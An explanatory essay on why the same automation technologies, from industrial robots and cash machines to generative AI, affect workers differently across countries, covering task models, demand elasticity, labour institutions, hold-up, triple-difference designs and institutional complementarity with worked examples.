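# Why the Same Automation Has Different Effects on Workers in Different Countries

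## The question and the economics behind it

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people did before. Many of the machines that changed ordinary jobs, such as cash machines, self-service tills, automatic telephone exchanges and industrial robots, reached the richer countries in nearly the same form, but what happened to workers afterwards varied much more. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, is now spreading across the same countries. Many economists and political scientists expect its effects to vary too, because labour law, unions and bargaining differ between countries.

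Industrial robots are the best-known case. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers in the United States lowered the employed share of the population by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent (quoted in Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026, *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*). *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found no loss of total employment in Germany, and *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) found that cheaper robots raised total employment in Japan.

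Call centres use broadly similar equipment everywhere, but their treatment of staff also varies by country. *The effects of national institutions and collective bargaining arrangements on job quality* (2009) used surveys from 2003 to 2006 and found that call centres in Austria, Denmark, France, Germany and Sweden dismissed fewer people and monitored performance less than those in Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom. Early figures on AI seem to diverge in the same way. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports a 13 per cent cut in hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds at firms that adopted AI, and effects of under 1 per cent in Denmark. This comparison is looser because the Danish figure is for employment in general.

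Why did workers in one country fare better than workers in another when the technology was the same? Would knowing a country's labour institutions help a forecaster predict the effects of AI there more accurately?

### How a machine changes the demand for labour

Economists who study automation usually start from tasks instead of jobs. Making a shirt takes design, spinning, weaving, accounting and selling, and a firm can assign each of these to a worker or a machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, order the tasks on a scale from N − 1 to N, with the tasks where people have the greatest advantage over machines at the top. Machines do the tasks below a cut-off point, I, and people do those above it. In the simplest version of the model, labour's share of the industry's income is N − I, the length of the scale above the cut-off.

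In an industry where workers do the tasks on 0.6 of the scale, they receive 60 per cent of value added (sales minus bought-in materials). If a new machine takes over another tenth of the scale, labour's share drops to 50 per cent. This loss of tasks to machines is called displacement, and it lowers demand for the workers who did them. The wage bill equals value added times labour's share, so it would fall by a sixth if nothing else changed.

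The firm bought the machine to save money, and cheaper production raises value added. The larger industry then needs more people for the tasks that machines cannot do, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the productivity effect. In the example, value added has to grow by 20 per cent to leave the wage bill where it was, and in the model it may grow by less. The creation of new tasks, which they call reinstatement, always raises the demand for labour in their model. When a textile firm adopts computerised design, N rises, and a rise of a tenth brings labour's share back to 60 per cent. Reinstatement has been large in practice, with about half of American employment growth between 1980 and 2015 coming in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed.

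Automation in one industry can also shift activity to others, which changes its effect on total demand for labour. Between about 1850 and 1870, as reapers and harvesters spread, labour's share of income in American farming fell from 33 to 17 per cent. But demand for labour in the whole economy rose, because activity moved into industry, where labour's share was higher and rising.

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the machines most dangerous to workers are "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, which are good enough to replace people but not good enough to save much money. How much a machine saves also depends on the wage of the person it replaces, so the same machine can raise labour demand where workers are scarce and wages are high, and reduce it where workers are plentiful and wages are low. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that this may be why automation seems to have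 gone better for workers in Germany, Japan and South Korea, whose workforces are ageing fast, than in the United States. If so, it is harder to credit institutions for the difference, because high wages can come from a shortage of middle-aged workers as well as from a union agreement.

### When lower prices save jobs

The productivity effect works largely through customer demand. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) expresses employment as the quantity customers buy divided by output per worker. Suppose 1,000 people make a product and a machine cuts the labour needed for each unit by 30 per cent. Seven hundred people can now make the old quantity, so employment stays at 1,000 only if sales rise by about 43 per cent, to 1/0.7 times their former level.

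Whether sales rise that far depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales grow when the price falls by one per cent. In Bessen's simple model, labour is the only cost and competition passes the whole saving on to customers, so the price also falls by 30 per cent. The calculation below assumes a constant elasticity.

| Price elasticity of demand | Change in sales | Workers needed (1,000 before) |
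|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +20% | 837 |
| 1.0 | +43% | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | +71% | 1,195 |

If wages are the only cost and firms pass on all the savings, jobs grow when the price elasticity of demand is above one and shrink when it is below one. Real industries need a higher elasticity. If automation cuts the labour needed per unit by 30 per cent, but wages are only half of the cost and nothing else gets cheaper, the price falls by 15 per cent, and the elasticity must be about 2.2 to keep everyone in work. A firm without competitors may not cut its price at all.

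Bessen uses the model to explain why the same industry can gain jobs from mechanisation for decades and then lose them. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so employment grew. At the start, most people could afford very little cloth, and each fall in price brought new buyers and new uses. Once people had most of the cloth they wanted, further price falls increased sales very little. Cotton and synthetic weaving employed over 300,000 American production workers in 1958 and 16,000 by 2011, though imports caused some of that loss. The same loom would have opposite effects on employment in two countries at different points on this path, even if their labour laws were identical.

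*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) extends the point to AI with a simulation in which AI systems compete with people for jobs at firms. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points when the demand elasticity is 1.5 and by 0.7 points when it is 4, although AI ends up doing about a third of the work in both cases. People lose out at 1.5, which is well above Bessen's threshold, presumably because AI can fill the new jobs as well as the old ones.

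### What to measure, and how employers adjust

The claim that a machine eliminated jobs can mean several things, and comparisons between countries go wrong when they mix these meanings. Jobs in one occupation or industry can fall while total employment holds steady, as in Germany, where new service jobs made up for the manufacturing jobs lost to robots. Current workers can also fare better than newcomers. German factory workers tended to stay longer at their plants, in new roles, while young people found fewer openings there.

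Wages can change even when employment does not. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, estimates with American data that workers recover only about 20 per cent of their wage losses by changing occupation, because automation and AI each affect clusters of jobs that need similar skills, so the nearest alternative is usually affected too. According to the European Training Foundation's *AI and the job market*, the most immediate effects of AI are on job quality, which covers the pace of work, autonomy and monitoring. These effects include both more interesting tasks and more intense work.

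Which of these outcomes changes depends on how the employer adjusts its workforce, known as the adjustment margin. Employers can dismiss people, leave vacancies unfilled, retrain staff, shorten hours, lower pay or outsource the work. Counting only dismissals can miss most of the fall in employment. In *Displacement Is Endogenous*, at an elasticity of 1.5, 21.6 fewer people are in work on average. Reduced hiring accounts for 13.0 of them and layoffs for 8.6, partly because firms take back most of the people they dismiss. A hiring freeze protects current employees but shuts out people looking for a first job, while a pay cut keeps everyone employed on less money.

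### Labour institutions

Institutions are supposed to matter because they make some of these margins cheaper than others. The most direct example is employment protection, the legal rules that make dismissal slower or more expensive. Italy, for instance, has long applied stricter rules to firms with more than 15 employees. *Employment Protection Works* (2026), a brief from TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, argues that such laws change how a labour market adjusts much more than how many people work, because firms hire less in uncertain times but also cut fewer jobs. TUAC is an advocate and opposes the OECD's advice to loosen these rules, but part of its evidence comes from the OECD.

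Bargaining coverage is the share of workers whose pay and conditions are set by a collective agreement. Ljunglöf's *Collective agreement coverage and the labour market organisations 2025* (2025) puts coverage in Sweden at 88 per cent of employees. The nearest American figure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026), is the 11.2 per cent of employees represented by unions in 2025. The OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage* attributes high and stable coverage to sector-wide agreements, which often apply to workers who never joined a union.

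A works council is an elected body of employees with legal rights to receive information, give its view or, on some matters, withhold consent. Germany is the standard example. Elsewhere, an agreement can provide some of these rights. In Belgium, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), a long-standing collective agreement requires employers to inform and consult staff in writing before introducing new technology that significantly affects employment or working conditions.

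Political scientists often sort countries by how firms hire, train and set pay. In liberal market economies, such as the United States and the United Kingdom, firms rely mainly on markets. In coordinated market economies, such as Germany and Sweden, they rely more on negotiated arrangements. Gingrich and Wu (2024), in *Comparative political economy of technology adoption*, explain why this difference should affect which machines firms buy. An employer who cannot easily dismiss people and must pay even less skilled workers well has reason to buy equipment that makes those workers more productive. Economists call this augmentation, meaning that the technology raises the output or value of the tasks workers keep, so demand for those workers holds or rises. Gingrich and Wu retell a story from a German factory where a robot nicknamed Green Hulk let one worker do the work of two. The plant moved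 the other workers to different tasks, and the staff liked the machine because it reduced the strain on their backs.

The survey evidence in Gingrich and Wu's paper fits the theory less well. Among manufacturing workers in western Europe, Nordic and Dutch workers reported more skill use and discretion than average. Austrian, Belgian and German workers reported less of both than workers in France, Ireland and the United Kingdom, despite having far more say through unions and councils. The survey did not measure technology directly, so this is weak evidence against the theory, but it is a reason not to treat the coordinated countries as one group.

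### The argument in five premises

The blog Truth on the Market gives a blunt version of the institutional view in *AI's Labor Impact Will Emerge from the Institutions That Govern Its Use* (2025): "the technology itself is not dictating outcomes—institutions are." It counts the way firms deploy AI and train their staff as part of the institutional context, which makes the claim very hard to refute. A narrower version, confined to labour institutions, has five premises:

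1. The technology was the same in the countries compared.
2. Outcomes for workers differed.
3. Institutions caused the difference, and differences in demand or demography did not.
4. The institutions acted in combination.
5. The same combinations will shape the effects of AI.

If all five hold, knowing a country's institutions should improve a forecast of what AI will do to its workers.

Countries with access to the same technology can differ in how much they use it. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up, and adoption is its actual use. In *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which covers 35 European countries, the country where people worked still predicted whether they used generative AI after allowing for their occupation, industry, education and size of workplace. Labour law may be part of the reason. The European Commission's *Employment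 protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (2026) finds that firms, especially large established ones, adopt less AI in countries with stricter employment protection. This is only an association, but if it holds, some protected workers will look unharmed because their employers never installed the technology, rather than because it did them little harm once installed.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that institutions cause the differences between countries, and the examples of cotton cloth and ageing workforces have already suggested two other explanations. Comparing regions within one country helps test the premise, since they share national laws and much of their economic history. Dauth and colleagues found that robots in Germany displaced workers mainly in areas with weaker unions. This fits the institutional account, although those areas may differ in other ways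 too.

Institutions are complementary when the presence of one increases the effect of the other. In the coordinated countries of the call-centre study, having both a union and a works council was associated with better job security, and employers could partly avoid both by outsourcing. Eight countries are too few to show whether the two together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

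The weakest step in the argument may be applying findings about older machines to AI. Robots took over manual work, while AI mostly affects cognitive work, where labour institutions, such as unions and collective agreements, are often weaker. In Sweden's private sector, collective agreements cover about 90 per cent of blue-collar workers and 76 per cent of white-collar workers. In American finance, 0.8 per cent of employees belong to a union.

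## When automation is the same in two countries

The institutional argument starts from the premise that workers in the countries compared faced the same technology. "The same" can mean the same device, the same price relative to wages, the same degree of use, or the same tasks replaced. Countries that match on one of these often differ on another, so workers' outcomes can diverge even if employers in both countries treat their staff the same way.

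### The same device, price, use and tasks

Industrial robots come close to being the same device everywhere. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, uses one definition to count them in every country, covering reprogrammable machines that can do several jobs and move along three or more axes. But the count gives a small, simple robot the same weight as a large, complex one, as Presidente (2022) points out in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*. Presidente also cites evidence that robot prices varied very little between six large economies.

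Robots that cost about the same save employers more where wages are higher. In *Robots and Firm Investment*, Benmelech and Zator (2023) take €45,000 as the average price of a robot and triple it to allow for the equipment around it. If a robot costing €135,000 replaces one worker and costs nothing to run, it pays for itself in under three years where that worker costs €50,000 a year, but takes more than thirteen where the worker costs €10,000.

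Robot use varies far more than robot prices do, even among rich countries. In car making, Presidente finds 5 robots per thousand employees in Ireland, 40 in the Netherlands and roughly 100 in Belgium, France, Japan and South Korea. National totals are harder to interpret. Benmelech and Zator show that most robots are in car plants and a few other kinds of factory, so Germany and Italy have high totals partly because of the industries they have.

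People with the same job title may also do different work. *Global distribution of (non-)routine work* (2019), a summary by the research institute IZA of a study by Piotr Lewandowski and colleagues, compares surveys of workers in 42 countries. Managers, professionals and technicians in poorer countries did more routine work than those in the United States, Germany or Scandinavia. The work of clerks and machine operators also varied a lot between countries, but without any clear link to national income, so clerks may do different work even in countries that are all rich.

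The same task can be easier to automate in one country than in another. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to judge, separately for each of 124 countries, whether current technology could take over a substantial part of each of 18,797 tasks at an acceptable cost under local conditions. The tasks came from an American database of occupations. For example, software can check land titles where the registry keeps formal records, but not where the answer depends on knowing the right person at the local office.

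The share of exposed tasks ranged from 3.3 per cent in South Sudan to 61.6 per cent in China. In low-income countries, 43.2 per cent of tasks counted as exposed under American conditions but not under local ones, compared with 6.7 per cent in high-income countries. The ranking of occupations by exposure was very close to the American ranking in rich countries, with a typical correlation of 0.95, but less close in poor countries, at 0.76. By this measure, researchers comparing rich countries can assume that the technology could replace roughly the same tasks in each, but that assumption would be badly wrong in a comparison of the United States with a low-income country.

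The scores are a model's estimates, not observations, and may partly reflect its assumptions about how rich each country is. Garg and colleagues therefore tested them against data on how many firms used AI. Adding the country-specific scores improved predictions in 19 of 23 countries, each of which they had left out when fitting the prediction model. The scores still measure exposure, not adoption. Garg and colleagues also compared them with income, internet use, schooling and the quality of regulation, but not with bargaining coverage or employment protection, so the Atlas does not test the role of labour institutions. It does indicate how much scope these institutions might have to affect outcomes, because for about half of the exposed tasks the technology could plausibly either replace workers or support them, depending on workers' abilities and on how managers organise the work.

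Exposure can also differ within an occupation. The model in *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) makes the value of an AI tool depend on what is scarce in a particular job. A program that drafts letters is very useful to a clerk who writes all day and almost useless to one who is on the telephone all day, so a single exposure score for clerks would be wrong for at least one of them.

### Adoption multiplied by response

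The direct effect of a new technology on a country's employment is adoption multiplied by the response. Adoption is measured here as the share of workers whose employers use the technology, and the response is the change in jobs at those employers.

| | Adoption | Change in jobs at adopters | Total change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 40% | −5% | −2% |
| Country B | 10% | −20% | −2% |

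Equal total job losses can hide the effect of the two countries' institutions. Adopters in country B cut jobs four times as deeply as those in country A. If adoption in country B rose to 40 per cent and adopters responded the same way, the country would lose 8 per cent of its jobs. That projection may be too high, since the first firms to adopt are probably those with the most work to automate. Unequal totals can also mislead. A country with 10 per cent adoption and a 5 per cent loss at adopters would lose only 0.5 per cent of its jobs, although its adopters cut the same share of jobs as those in country A.

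The calculation leaves out firms that do not adopt. Benmelech and Zator find that German establishments with robots grew about 10 percentage points faster over five years than those without. Growing firms may be the ones that buy robots, so this does not show that robots create jobs. Jobs can also disappear at competitors that fall behind. If adopters employ 40 per cent of workers and grow by 5 per cent, while all other firms shrink by 5 per cent, total employment falls by 1 per cent, although a study of adopters alone would find a gain.

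The result also depends on who counts as an adopter. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, although the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 7 per cent of American firms used AI to produce goods or services in 2025. If jobs fell by 1 per cent, the loss per adopter would be 1.4 per cent on the wide definition and 14 per cent on the narrow one. Two countries with the same response could therefore appear to differ greatly if their statistical offices define adoption differently.

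### Why employers adopt

Employers buy machines for reasons that also affect jobs directly, and some of those reasons come from labour institutions. A researcher therefore can't compare countries with high and low adoption and attribute the difference in jobs to the machines, as they could if employers adopted machines at random.

The simplest case is a high minimum wage, which can lead firms to adopt more robots. In *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026) compared similar American manufacturers on either side of state borders, where the minimum wage differs. A 10 per cent higher minimum wage raised robot adoption by roughly 8 per cent relative to its average, for example from 5 to 5.4 per cent of plants. Fortune (2026) reports similar findings from China and from Germany, where plants with many routine manual workers responded most to the national minimum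 wage introduced in 2015. The American comparison is more convincing than one between countries because it stays within one country, but the study did not measure what happened to the workers afterwards.

Organised workers can give employers another reason to automate. The reason is a problem economists call hold-up, in which one side has to invest before bargaining and the other can then demand more because the investor cannot get the money back. A car maker, for instance, has to install presses for body parts before it hires people to run them, and few buyers outside the industry want the presses. Once they are in place, a strike is very expensive for the firm.

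Presidente's model puts this into an equation for the wage:

w = β[pf(k) − (1 − σ)rk]

Here β is the workers' bargaining power, between 0 and 1, pf(k) is the value of what a worker produces, rk is the cost of the equipment, and σ is the fraction of that cost the firm loses if production stops. Suppose output is worth 100, the equipment costs 60 and β is 0.5. If the firm could recover the whole cost (σ = 0), it would bargain with the workers over 40, and the wage would be 20. If it could recover nothing (σ = 1), they would bargain over the full 100, the wage would be 50, and the firm would lose 10. If σ were still 1 but β were 0.3, the wage would be 30 and the firm would make 10.

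An employer who expects the loss will not build the usual kind of plant. Robots can help the firm avoid the loss, because it does not have to bargain with them and can reprogram or resell them. Strong labour institutions should therefore lead to more robots, especially in industries whose equipment is hard to resell.

To test this, Presidente used yearly robot purchases in 18 industries across OECD countries between 1993 and 2015. Industries with little trade in second-hand equipment bought about 0.2 to 0.4 more robots per thousand workers in countries with stronger constitutional labour rights, stronger employee representation or higher bargaining coverage. Union membership made no detectable difference, and only the result for employee representation was significant at the 5 per cent level. The data are for whole industries, and Presidente accepts that the relationship may not be causal.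 Car makers in Japan and France both use about 100 robots per thousand employees, even though collective agreements cover well under 20 per cent of workers in Japan and almost 100 per cent in France. Japan's ageing workforce may explain why its car makers use so many robots despite low coverage.

Presidente finds it hard to reconcile the hold-up theory with the German evidence that robots displaced fewer workers in areas with stronger unions. The two may be compatible, because strong unions could lead employers to buy more robots, as the theory predicts, but cut fewer jobs for each one, as the German evidence suggests. The total effect on jobs would then depend on which influence was larger, and comparing totals could not separate them.

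The theory predicts the opposite for equipment that needs workers to run it, and Presidente finds less investment in such equipment where labour institutions are strong. Whether strong bargaining speeds up AI adoption would therefore depend on whether firms expect AI to replace their staff or to be used by them. The European Commission finds that firms adopt less AI where employment protection is stricter, which would fit the second case, though employment protection is not the same as bargaining power.

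Employers also automate when they cannot find staff. Benmelech and Zator used a large German survey in which establishments rated their automation and digitisation on a scale from 1 to 10. Those that reported difficulty finding workers in 2014 scored higher two years later, by 10 to 15 per cent of a standard deviation. The result was similar for the number of robots that firms added between 2014 and 2018. The effect is modest, and the causation could run the other way, since new machines may need specialists who are hard to recruit. They therefore looked at shortages reported by other firms in the same district, over which a single firm has little influence. Firms in districts with more shortages automated more, and this was also true of exporters, whose sales depend little on the local economy.

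The effects of labour shortages and institutions are difficult to separate even here. Industry-wide agreements in Germany limit how much employers can adjust pay, so a shortage often leads to unfilled vacancies instead of higher wages. Firms that complained of high labour costs did not automate more than others. In a country with more flexible pay, the same shortage might have raised wages, and a researcher might have concluded that high wages caused automation.

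Staff shortages were linked to more robot adoption only in manufacturing and mining. In finance, education, health and professional services, firms short of staff adopted less digital technology. Benmelech and Zator take this as a sign that digital technologies mostly complement workers in those industries. If so, ageing countries may not automate office work as readily as they automated factories.

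### Who uses generative AI in Europe

People in different countries can open the same generative AI chatbot in a browser, but use of the technology varied widely. Among the 35 countries in *From Exposure to Adoption*, the share of workers using generative AI in 2024 ranged from under 3 per cent in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. Overall, workers in more exposed occupations were much more likely to use it. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, 1.5 per cent of workers did, compared with nearly 25 per cent in the most exposed fifth. In Romania and Portugal, however, even workers in highly exposed occupations rarely used it.

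Most of this variation was related to computer use. The link between exposure and use was much stronger in countries where more people worked at a computer almost all the time, with a correlation of 0.88. Among countries with similar computer use, the link was stronger where more workers received training and where jobs involved more abstract thinking. Output per worker made no difference. Each occupation has the same exposure score in every country, so a weak link in one country may also mean that occupations involve different work there.

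Within countries, among people whose jobs were exposed to AI, those with more say over decisions in their organisation were more likely to use it. But the link between exposure and use was not detectably stronger in countries where workers had more say on average. The survey measured individuals' experience of being consulted, not the legal rights of works councils, so it cannot show whether national rules on consultation affect adoption.

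Managers seem to matter more for the gap in AI use between Europe and the United States. In the surveys by Bick and colleagues, 43 per cent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026, compared with 32 per cent in six European countries. Differences in the workforce, the mix of occupations and industries, and firm size accounted for 55 per cent of the gap. Together with differences in how far employers encouraged staff to use AI, they accounted for nearly all of it. Institutions may still play a role, since labour law and collective agreements may influence whether employers encourage AI use.

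The differences may not last, either. *AI makes its way into the office* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports European Central Bank figures that put the share of euro-area workers using AI at 26 per cent in 2024 and 52 per cent in 2026. In August 2026, 44 per cent of employed people in the bank's survey used AI at work at least once a week, according to *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* (Hürriyet Daily News). The survey questions differ, so the levels are not strictly comparable, but use is growing fast enough that the gaps between countries in 2024 may largely reflect when each started using AI.

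Comparing only countries with equal adoption would isolate the response to automation, but it would also remove any effect that institutions have through adoption. If strict employment protection saves jobs by discouraging employers from buying machines, this comparison would make it look ineffective.

### A natural experiment across countries

A natural experiment gets around the problem by using an event that none of the countries controlled, usually the date when a technology became available. For a comparison of two countries it needs four conditions:

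1. The technology becomes available in both countries at the same time, for reasons unrelated to either country's labour market, and employers do not adjust in advance.
2. Researchers can sort workers into exposed and unexposed groups using data from before that date, and the groups do similar work in both countries.
3. Without the technology, the gap between exposed and unexposed workers would have changed by the same amount in both countries.
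4. The technology does not affect the unexposed workers, for example by sending displaced people to compete for their jobs, and does not move work from one country to the other.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 comes close to meeting the first condition. The third condition is usually the hardest to defend, and researchers can check it only indirectly, by seeing whether outcomes in the two countries moved in parallel in the years before the automation.

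The calculation is a triple difference. Write E for the employment of exposed workers and U for that of unexposed workers. The difference between the effects in countries A and B is then:

[(E after − E before) − (U after − U before)] in country A, minus [(E after − E before) − (U after − U before)] in country B

Comparing after with before removes permanent differences between groups. Subtracting the unexposed workers removes whatever affected everyone in the country, such as a recession. Subtracting country B removes whatever affected exposed occupations in both countries, such as a worldwide slump in hiring programmers. In this invented example, employment in each group starts at 100:

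| | Exposed workers, after | Unexposed workers, after | Exposed minus unexposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 94 | 101 | −7 |
| Country B | 99 | 102 | −3 |

The triple difference is −7 minus −3, or −4, so the technology reduced exposed employment by four points more in country A. Different adoption rates may explain this gap in total effects. Suppose the technology reached 40 per cent of exposed workers in country A, 10 per cent in country B and no unexposed workers in either. Dividing each country's effect by its adoption rate gives a loss of 17.5 per cent among the workers reached in country A and 30 per cent in country B, which reverses the ranking. This division is valid only if all the lost jobs were at firms that adopted the technology, and the German robot data suggest that some may have been at other firms.

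Benmelech and Zator apply the same method within Germany, comparing regions instead of countries. Their example uses car makers, which added many robots between 2005 and 2015, and paper makers, which added hardly any. Car makers in high-automation regions differ from those in low-automation regions because of both robots and location. Paper makers in the same regions differ only because of location, so subtracting their difference from the car makers' difference leaves the effect of robots. The method assumes that location affects both industries equally. This is a fairly strong assumption for two German regions and a much stronger one for two countries, whose car and paper industries may sell to different markets.

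*From Exposure to Adoption* faces the same difficulty with AI. It compares occupations across countries and finds no clear effect of AI use on whether workers said that technology had removed or created tasks in their jobs. The main risk in this comparison is that some other change reorganised exposed occupations most in the countries where AI use was high. Remote working is the most obvious possibility, so the study controls for how many people worked from home.

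Even a triple difference that met all four conditions would show only that the technology had different effects in the two countries, not that labour institutions were the reason. Countries A and B may also differ in the age of their workforce, their wages, their use of computers and the demand for their products. Any of these could be the moderator, the condition that changes the size of the effect. To attribute the difference to institutions, researchers need countries that have different institutions but are alike in these other respects, or a reform that changed one country's rules while little else changed.

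### How much a few countries can show

Researchers often have records on millions of workers, but each country has only one national bargaining system. Adding more workers makes the estimate for each country more precise, but the number of countries limits the evidence on whether institutions explain the differences between them.

A permutation test shows how strict the limit is. Suppose exposed workers did better on average in four countries with strong labour institutions than in four with weak ones. If institutions made no difference, every way of assigning the labels "strong" and "weak" would be equally likely. There are 70 ways to choose four countries out of eight, and the p-value is the share of these that produce a gap at least as large as the real one. It cannot be lower than 1 in 70, or about 0.014, and it reaches that level only if every country with strong institutions did better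 than every country with weak ones.

| Countries in each group | Ways to assign the labels | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 |

With two countries in each group, even a perfect result would occur by chance one time in six. With four in each, the p-value rises to at least 0.029 if the worst country in the strong group does even slightly worse than the best in the weak group. A two-sided test, which also allows for institutions that harm workers, doubles these figures. In the call-centre study described earlier, five coordinated and three liberal countries can be assigned to the two groups in 56 ways, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.018.

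The test also treats the labels as randomly assigned. But Denmark and Sweden have similar institutions partly because they share a history, and they resemble each other in many other ways that might protect workers, so they provide less evidence than two unrelated countries would. More countries help, but only to a limited extent. Even with 35 countries, *From Exposure to Adoption* could examine national characteristics only one at a time, after allowing for computer use.

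Comparing regions or states provides many more cases, as in the study of American state borders, but it works only for rules that vary within a country, as minimum wages and union strength often do. Employment protection and the rights of works councils usually apply to the whole country, so researchers have to compare countries or study reforms. Testing whether two institutions reinforce each other is harder still, because it requires countries with both institutions, with neither, with only the first, and with only the second. Eight countries split evenly among these four groups would leave two in each.

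## Institutions that work in combination

Dismissal protection may save more jobs where employers also provide firm-based training, which teaches staff skills beyond their current job. Suppose cash machines reach similar banks in four countries that differ only in these two institutions, and each bank starts with 100 tellers. This invented table shows how many still work there five years later.

| | No dismissal protection | Dismissal protection |
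|---|---|---|
| No firm-based training | 70 | 74 |
| Firm-based training | 72 | 90 |

Training alone saves 2 jobs and dismissal protection alone saves 4. If the effects simply added up, a country with both would save 6 jobs, but here it saves 20. The other 14 are a bonus from the combination. Write Y(1,1) for the outcome with both institutions, Y(1,0) for training alone, Y(0,1) for protection alone and Y(0,0) for neither. The bonus is then:

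Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0) = 90 − 72 − 74 + 70 = 14

The institutions are complementary if this number is above zero. If it is zero, each saves the same number of jobs with or without the other. If it is negative, each saves more jobs where the other is missing. Hall and Soskice call such institutions "substitutable" in *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism*, the 2001 chapter that set out the division between liberal and coordinated economies.

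The formal definition comes from Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, an essay on Japanese companies. They call activities complementary if doing more of one raises the return to doing more of another:

f(x) − f(x ∧ y) ≤ f(x ∨ y) − f(y)

Here f is the outcome, x and y are two arrangements, x ∧ y is the arrangement with the lower level of each activity, and x ∨ y is the one with the higher level of each. If x is training alone and y is protection alone, x ∧ y is neither and x ∨ y is both. The inequality becomes 72 − 70 ≤ 90 − 74, so training saves 2 jobs without protection and 16 with it. The difference is again 14, and it is the same if protection is added second. With three or more institutions, it is enough to check the inequality for each pair while holding the others fixed.

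Two institutions can be complementary even if each does harm alone. If the table had 68 for training alone and 66 for protection alone, the bonus would be 26. Milgrom and Roberts use this idea to explain why foreign companies that copied single Japanese practices often failed. Such complementarity also makes reform difficult, because a government that introduces the institutions one at a time may see results worsen at first and give up.

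The size of the bonus depends on the outcome and how researchers measure it. Suppose that 50 tellers keep their jobs with neither institution, 60 with either one alone and 72 with both. The bonus is 2 jobs, because the two separate gains of 10 would add up to only 70. But each institution raises the number by 20 per cent whether or not the other is present, so there is no bonus in percentage terms. The choice of outcome matters even more. Hall and Soskice define complementarity by total returns, regardless of who receives them, so institutions that are complementary for profits may not be complementary for jobs.

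The argument about automation requires the bonus from combining two institutions to appear in the machine's effect on workers. Two institutions that together keep people employed through any downturn would produce the same table even if cash machines had no effect on jobs. Ruling that out requires comparing exposed and unexposed workers, before and after the machines arrived, in all four kinds of country. This comparison uses sixteen averages, twice as many as the triple difference between two countries.

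### Why a pair might do more than its parts

Dismissal protection makes it more expensive to replace a worker, while firm-based training makes it cheaper to move that worker to another job. Suppose a bank needs one fewer teller and one more mortgage adviser. Retraining the teller costs €30,000, or €15,000 if she already has broad training. Dismissing her and hiring an adviser costs €10,000, or €20,000 under dismissal protection. Retraining is therefore cheaper only when the teller has both broad training and dismissal protection.

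| | Cost of retraining | Cost of replacing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither institution | €30,000 | €10,000 | Replace |
| Training only | €15,000 | €10,000 | Replace |
| Protection only | €30,000 | €20,000 | Replace |
| Both | €15,000 | €20,000 | Retrain |

The bank changes its decision only when both institutions are in place. In practice, costs differ from worker to worker, so either institution alone would probably save a few jobs. Whether the institutions complement each other also depends on how high the costs are. If protection raised the cost of replacement to €40,000, the bank would retrain even tellers without broad training, so broad training beforehand would save no additional jobs.

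Milgrom and Roberts report that from at least the early 1950s, large Japanese companies almost never dismissed a permanent employee without specific cause. Keeping these employees would have been extremely expensive if the companies could not give them new work as technology changed, so the companies also trained them extensively, kept work rules flexible and transferred people often. Bonuses linked to company performance made up 25 to 30 per cent of pay in normal years, so a company could also cut its wage bill in a bad year without cutting jobs.

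Training raises the question of who pays for it. Economists long assumed that employers would not pay for skills that are useful elsewhere, because a trained worker could demand the full value of those skills or leave. In the late 1990s Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke showed that employers will pay if wages are compressed, meaning that pay rises less with skill than output does. If training costs €4,000 a year and raises a worker's output by €10,000, an employer who has to raise pay by the full €10,000 loses €4,000. If a collective agreement narrows pay differences so that pay rises by only €3,000, the employer gains €3,000. In general, the employer pays for training up to the skill level s at which

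f′(s) − w′(s) = c′(s)

where f is the worker's output, w the wage and c the cost of training, and each term is the change from a little more skill. If pay rises as fast as output, the left side is zero and the employer pays for nothing.

Compressed pay also gives employers more reason to buy equipment that makes lower-paid workers more productive, because the employers keep more of the gain. But an agreement that raises the lowest wages also increases the savings from replacing those workers with machines, much as higher minimum wages led American manufacturers to buy more robots. Compressed pay therefore helps lower-paid workers most where training can raise their output a lot and dismissing them is expensive.

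Employers who train workers also risk losing them to rivals who do not. In Germany, as Hall and Soskice describe, industry-wide agreements set similar pay for similar skills, so rivals find it harder to attract trained workers with better offers. Employers' associations press large companies to take on apprentices. They also agree skill standards with the unions, so workers know that other companies will recognise what they learn.

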